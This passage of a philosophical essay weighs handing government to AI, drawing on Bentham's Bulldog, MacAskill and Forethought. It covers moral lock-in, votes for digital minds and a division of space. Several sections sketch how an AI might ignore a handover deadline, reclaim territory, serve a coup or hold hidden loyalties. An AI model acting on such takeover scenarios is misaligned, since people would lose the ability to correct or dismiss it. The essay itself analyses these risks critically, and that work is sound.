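Reactions to cases like these may also reflect attachment to the familiar. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. Large shares chose to stay, though how large depended on what he told them about their real lives. A fair test of the two worlds would ask someone who had grown up in the AI-run one, and she might be alarmed by 100 strangers voting on her valley.

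Defenders of AI rule can add that people lead full lives without governing anyone. In a country of 50 million with 500 national legislators, only one person in 100,000 makes national laws at any time. The rest raise children, build things, play music and run clubs. A single vote among millions almost never changes an election, so Marta would lose very little personal control by moving to the AI-run world.

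This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that life under an AI government would be empty, but a weaker one to people who value what they do together. A player who never scores still wins the match with her team, and someone who campaigned for women's suffrage could be proud of the result even if her own efforts weren't decisive. In the AI-run world, Marta could still campaign, but only by petitioning the AI. People who care about shared achievement have the most reason to keep the large decisions about where a society is heading, and could give up decisions about tax assessment without much regret.

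### Which decisions each theory reserves

The theories often imply the same conclusion about a particular decision, even when their reasons differ. Some entries extend an argument beyond the cases its author discussed.

| Theory | Allocating a donor liver | Punishing an offender | Laws and budgets | Choosing or dismissing the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only results count | AI | AI | AI | AI, once it clearly decides better |
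| Raz's service view | AI | AI | AI, for those who do better by following it | Unclear; people may have reason to decide for themselves |
| Consent | Either, if people agreed to it | Either, if people agreed to it | Either, if people agreed to it | People, at least at the start |
| Estlund | AI predicts; people weigh the aims | People, where reasonable views differ | People, where reasonable views differ | People |
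| Pettit | AI, under public control | AI, under public control | AI, if people can overrule it | People |
| Responsibility | AI may be better, by Danaher's argument | People, by an extension of Sparrow's | Unclear | Unclear |
| Brennan-Marquez and Henderson | Unclear; a physician may need a liver one day | People | Probably people, who live under the laws | Probably people |
| Agency and meaning | AI | AI | People set the direction | People |

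Most of the theories that would leave any decisions to humans include the choice of government. They differ most over punishment. Pettit could accept an AI judge under public control, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could not, however good the judge was.

Facts could settle some of these disagreements. Viehoff's objection would be much weaker if people could reliably tell which AI judged well. A country could test its power to dismiss the AI by dismissing it. Researchers could study whether people under AI government felt useless, and whether leaving tragic choices to AI relieved them or made them callous. They could also test one part of the argument from role-reversibility by comparing the sentences given by judges who might plausibly face similar charges with those given by judges who never would.

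Suppose everything that happens to Marta, and everything she feels, is the same whether AI makes every decision or humans keep some for themselves. Pettit thinks she still has a complaint if AI decides everything, because of what it could do to her. Someone who cares only about results thinks that a power nobody ever misuses does no harm. No study could settle this, because they could agree on every fact about both worlds and still disagree about whether she has a complaint.

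Asking how much it matters who decides might lead to more progress than asking whether it does. Suppose an AI-run world of 10 million people saves more lives each year than a human-run one. Someone who would switch to it for one extra life a year treats self-government as a tie-breaker. Someone who would hold out until it saved 10,000 thinks self-government is worth a great many deaths. A survey could find out where most people would switch, but not whether they were right. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even 10,000 far underestimates what is at stake, because he expects humans who stay in charge to make moral mistakes on an enormous scale.

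## Moral error, the interests of AI and choices that cannot be undone

Bentham's Bulldog expects grave mistakes partly because people have always made them. Past societies discriminated systematically, fought needless wars and tortured prisoners, and most of their members saw nothing wrong. He thinks it would be very suspicious if our society were the first to avoid errors of that size. Such errors have so far affected only one planet, but if people or their machines settle other galaxies, a single error could affect billions of times as many lives and last as long as civilisation does.

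### Three worlds

He sorts possible futures into three kinds. In the *optimal* world, whoever is in charge uses resources according to the correct moral view. In the *compromise* world, they follow a bargain among reasonable views, such as his moral parliament. In the *unguided* world, nobody aims for either outcome, and the result comes from politics, markets and habit, much as it does today.

He guesses that the compromise world is worth less than a tenth of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the compromise. He expects a well-planned handover to lead to the optimal world if there are objective moral truths, and to the compromise world if there are none. He thinks continued human control probably leads to the unguided world.

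His main example of why the steps are so steep comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Supporters of a critical level count an extra life as a gain if its welfare is above that level and as a loss if it is below. Suppose the resources around one star could support either 100,000 people with a welfare of 1 each or 100 people with a welfare of 10 each, and the critical level is 5.

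| | 100,000 people at 1 | 100 people at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalist's score | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Critical-level score | 100,000 × (1 − 5) = −400,000 | 100 × (10 − 5) = 500 |

A totalist would say that the small population wastes 99% of what the star could have provided. A supporter of the critical level would rather leave the star empty than create the large population. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without agreeing, and anyone who settles space will have to choose, if only by default.

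William MacAskill has written a series on the wider idea that a future without any catastrophe could still miss most of its potential. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future we would then get would have less than 10% of the value of the best we could feasibly reach. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk to survival would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

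Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, suggests that value may work like a product of separate factors, such as how people treat digital minds, how many lives they create and how varied those lives are. A very low score on any one factor would then make the overall value very low. If five factors each fall at random between 0 and 1, they average 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. A civilisation that scored 0.8 on all five would reach 0.33.

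Much of the pessimism comes from multiplying the five scores. Someone who averaged them would give that civilisation 0.8 and call it a success. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person who has everything except good mental health, whose life may be much worse than an average of its parts would suggest. The comparison is persuasive about depression, but it is less obvious that a free, happy and slightly monotonous society has lost most of its value.

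### How likely a handover would have to be to succeed

The three worlds allow a rough calculation. Take Bentham's Bulldog's ratios at their upper limit and score the optimal world 100, the compromise world 10 and the unguided world 1. Score a failed handover 0. If *S* is the value of a successful handover, *H* the value of the human-run world and *F* the value of failure, handover has the higher expected value when its probability of success, *p*, satisfies:

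*p* > (*H* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

| Assumption | Success | Human-run world | Failure | Handover wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success means the optimal world | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Success means the compromise world | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| The human-run world is fairly good | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Failure is worse than nothing | 100 | 1 | −50 | 34% |
| Compromise world, and failure is worse than nothing | 10 | 1 | −50 | 85% |
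| Fairly good human-run world, and failure is worse than nothing | 100 | 60 | −50 | 73% |

The scores are invented, but they show how much the choice depends on the values assigned. Anyone who accepts the top row should prefer a handover with a 98% chance of total failure to permanent human control. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend this, and wants strong evidence of alignment before any handover. But few people would take that bet even if no better one were available, which suggests that few think a human-run future is worth only a hundredth of the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by bets of this sort. They admit that views on which value keeps rising with resources can look fanatical, because such views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system.

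The value of the human-run world matters most, but there is little evidence about it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* offers a little, based on how much billionaires give away. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. So great wealth doesn't reliably lead people to do good, though today's billionaires may be a poor guide to how a whole civilisation with excellent AI advisers would behave.

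The score also depends on the values of whoever assigns it. In one possible future, a hundred billion people live freely, happily and at peace on a restored Earth and a few other worlds. Someone who cares mainly about lives like these might give that future 90, while a totalist would give it almost nothing because so many galaxies would be empty. MacAskill says his argument doesn't require objective moral facts. But if there are none, these two people can disagree about *H* without either being mistaken.

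The probability of success is no easier to estimate, and the argument for a low *H* tends to lower it too, because if the best future is a tiny target, AI can also miss it. An AI with an independent 80% chance of answering each of five moral questions correctly would get all five right only 33% of the time. It might then apply its wrong answer to every star it reached, whereas humans would probably disagree and try several answers. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls success "reasonably likely, though not guaranteed"; the doubt arises because nobody can check most philosophical answers. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse doubted that letting AIs grade their own philosophy would work well enough.

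Even the people who started this discussion have not settled what AI should aim for. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes how MacAskill became troubled by the thought that the best future might consist of trillions of copies of one ideal digital life. He now argues for "saturationism", the view that extra lives stop adding value once enough similar ones exist. An AI that followed this view would use a galaxy very differently from one that followed totalism, on which every extra good life adds its full value.

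The table also leaves out the option of waiting. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the expansion of the universe puts about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a delay of 1,000 years would put about 0.00002% of them out of range. Suppose handover has a 30% chance of success today and a 90% chance after 1,000 years of work on alignment. Acting now is then worth 30 points, while waiting is worth 72, even with a 20% chance that something goes irreparably wrong in the meantime. So the enormous stakes that make handover attractive are also an excellent reason not to rush it, unless waiting is very dangerous. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is about whether to hand over, not when, but he is wary of measures to prevent handover in the short term because they might prevent it for good.

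### Votes for digital minds

Another of his arguments doesn't require AI to be good at philosophy. Nearly all future beings may be digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human, and warns readers not to take the number too literally. Even if there is only one chance in a thousand that computers can run conscious minds, the expected number would be a trillion per human.

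If digital minds come to far outnumber humans and have interests that count, a government of humans alone would leave nearly everyone without a say. Giving digital minds the vote would follow the liberal tradition of extending rights to people whom earlier generations excluded. It would also hand them control, because they could outvote humans in every election. Anyone who believes in both equal votes and permanent human rule would then have to give up one of them.

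But people could decide not to create so many of these minds, and nobody is disenfranchised by never existing. A totalist would regret the missing lives, but that is a different complaint. The decision to create minds with moral claims is also a good one to reserve for humans, since people can always create them later, whereas getting rid of them might amount to killing them.

It is also very uncertain whether AI systems are, or could be, conscious. An AI trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any, and its maker can train it to deny having feelings. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) predicts that companies will train AIs not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. Neither an AI's complaints nor its silence would then be strong evidence of whether it is conscious. A mistake in either direction could be terrible.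 People might exploit trillions of conscious beings, or they might hand their government to software that feels nothing, which would benefit nobody.

Having interests doesn't automatically entitle a being to vote. Babies and animals have interests, and the law protects them without giving them the vote. People could give AIs protection from suffering, or a right to be switched off on request, long before considering political rights. MacAskill thinks that paying AIs and letting them own themselves might reduce their reasons for seizing power, but that giving them too many rights too early could make a loss of control more likely. A supporter of votes for AI can reply that groups without the vote depend on voters' goodwill, which can protect them very little, as it does animals in factory farms.

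Copying is a harder problem. Equal votes work reasonably well among humans because it takes years to raise a voter, who may then disagree with their parents. If a country with 50 million human voters granted citizenship to an AI model, the company that trained it could run 60 million copies overnight. If the copies all voted the same way, they would win, and the company would in effect have chosen the government.

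The country could give all the copies one vote to share, or reserve a fixed share of seats for AIs however many there are, much as every US state has two senators regardless of its population. Either rule would stop a company from creating a majority by making more copies. But if the copies led separate lives and each became a person, one sixty-millionth of a vote would be an insult. Every cap that protects humans from being outvoted also gives a digital citizen less voting power than a human one, so a democracy would have to decide how much inequality it could defend.

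Pope Leo's objection, that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, applies even if AI is conscious. A company might set up an AI as a legal person with a small bank account and let it run a dangerous business. Victims could sue the AI and win, but it wouldn't have the money to pay them. Ordinary companies already allow some of this, since shareholders usually don't pay a bankrupt firm's debts. A law could avoid the problem by forbidding cruelty to AIs while keeping their owners liable for what the AIs do. The problem would be harder to avoid if an AI owned itself, because there would be no separate owner to hold liable.

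### How an error becomes permanent

People have recovered from many moral errors, at least in part, but lock-in would take away the chance to recover. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill defines lock-in as a wide range of possible long-term outcomes shrinking to a much narrower one. Society may continue to change, but only within that narrower range. In the past, change came when rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, rivals invaded or new inventions disrupted people's plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could weaken all these sources of change within our lifetimes.

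An AI could preserve today's values by enforcing a constitution. Its makers would train it to understand the text, put police and military machines under its authority and store copies of it in several places. They could periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. If Americans had done this in 1788, the AI might still be returning escaped slaves to their owners, as the Constitution then required. An AI that also respected the amendment procedure would have let Americans change that rule, though in reality abolition took a civil war.

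Bentham's Bulldog also fears this outcome, so he wants AIs that revise their values. But developers could cause it by accident. He and Moorhouse discussed the danger that people will keep rejecting moral conclusions they find weird until AI settles on something comfortable and mediocre.

A small group of humans could do the same, probably with worse values, if obedient AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse their orders. Forethought's warning signs include AI that is loyal to a leader personally rather than to the office, AI with a hidden loyalty to someone, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. A ruler who lived much longer would need no successor, and might design new citizens to approve of the regime. Such a ruler wouldn't need permanent control at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20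 years, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

In that future a human makes every important decision, so a promise to keep humans in control wouldn't rule it out. An AI that follows any order from its commander won't seize power for itself, but it is ideal for carrying out a coup. Governments could require military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buy it from several suppliers so that no single company controls it all. But someone would then have to teach the AI which orders are unlawful, and if it got this wrong, it might refuse lawful orders from a legitimate president.

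Even free people might stop changing their minds. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die, and wonders whether moral progress happens the same way. If so, very long lives would slow it. Parents might choose their children's values, and a zealot might alter their own brain so that no evidence could weaken their faith. AI advisers wouldn't necessarily help, because people might pick ones that agreed with them, as politicians already tend to do with human advisers.

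Bentham's Bulldog denies that handing power to AI is especially irreversible. He sees no obvious reason why human power that might later pass to AI is less risky than AI power that might later pass to humans. But humans in control can hand over power whenever they like, whereas humans who have already done so may get it back only if the AI agrees. His point is much stronger when the human in control is a dictator with an AI army, who would never hand over power. As long as it lasts, an ordinary democracy is easier to correct than either a dictator or an AI that nobody can dismiss, because voters can force it to change course.

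People who handed over power would also have to decide whether to keep a way to take it back. On the podcast, the alternative was to "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Without a way back, nobody could correct an AI that had made a mistake, but people who had one might use it just when the AI was doing something right but unpopular. Giving up that option makes sense only if people trust the AI's judgement more than their own future judgement, and that much trust would be hard to justify before the AI has governed anything.

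MacAskill favours agreements that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. If people handed decisions to an AI for 20 years, they would have a fixed date on which to judge the arrangement, but if the AI were powerful enough to ignore that date, the handover would end on time only if the AI chose to comply.

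The economist Robin Hanson suggests a more distant limit in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where he argues that whoever dominated Earth would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

### Dividing up space

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources, while AIs direct the rest. This might avoid the choice between human and AI rule. Forethought describes a similar trade, in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other galaxy they can reach.

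This proposal comes much closer than any other in the debate to satisfying both sides, because they want different things. There are about 20 billion reachable galaxies. If humans kept one of them, a totalist would lose 0.000000005% of the total, and someone who mainly wanted good lives on and around Earth would lose almost nothing. Each could rate the result at nearly 100 on their own scale.

Leaving the other galaxies to AI works less well if humans want them too. A religious movement might want to spread its faith to every star, or a very rich person might want more galaxies than a rival. People also care about what happens in distant places they never visit. Most would object to torture chambers in Andromeda, and many would object to a galaxy packed with barely happy lives, which a totalist AI might consider the best possible outcome. Bargaining can also make matters worse, because a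 party that doesn't care about suffering can threaten to create it to get a larger share.

Within the solar system, people could still make all the mistakes that Bentham's Bulldog fears, including mistreating animals and digital minds. He accepts this in exchange for better decisions elsewhere, but those mistreated might not. If the AIs stepped in to protect them, humans would no longer fully control even their own part of space.

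The agreement would also be extremely lopsided. An AI with the resources of billions of galaxies could take back the solar system at any time, so humans would depend on its good faith, as in any trust handoff. Humans would be safer if star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, which Forethought considers plausible. In that case nobody could drive them out of the solar system, but they could never correct what the AIs did anywhere else.

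The first division of space could be very hard to change, and it could come early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, one country or company could claim most of the universe before anybody had tested an AI's moral judgement.

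He would rather delay the decision. Current space law does not make clear which private uses of space resources are allowed. He suggests adding a clause to new laws or treaties that requires international agreement for any journey beyond the solar system, perhaps with an exception for science. No government or company is ready to settle another star system, so none would have to stop anything it is now doing.
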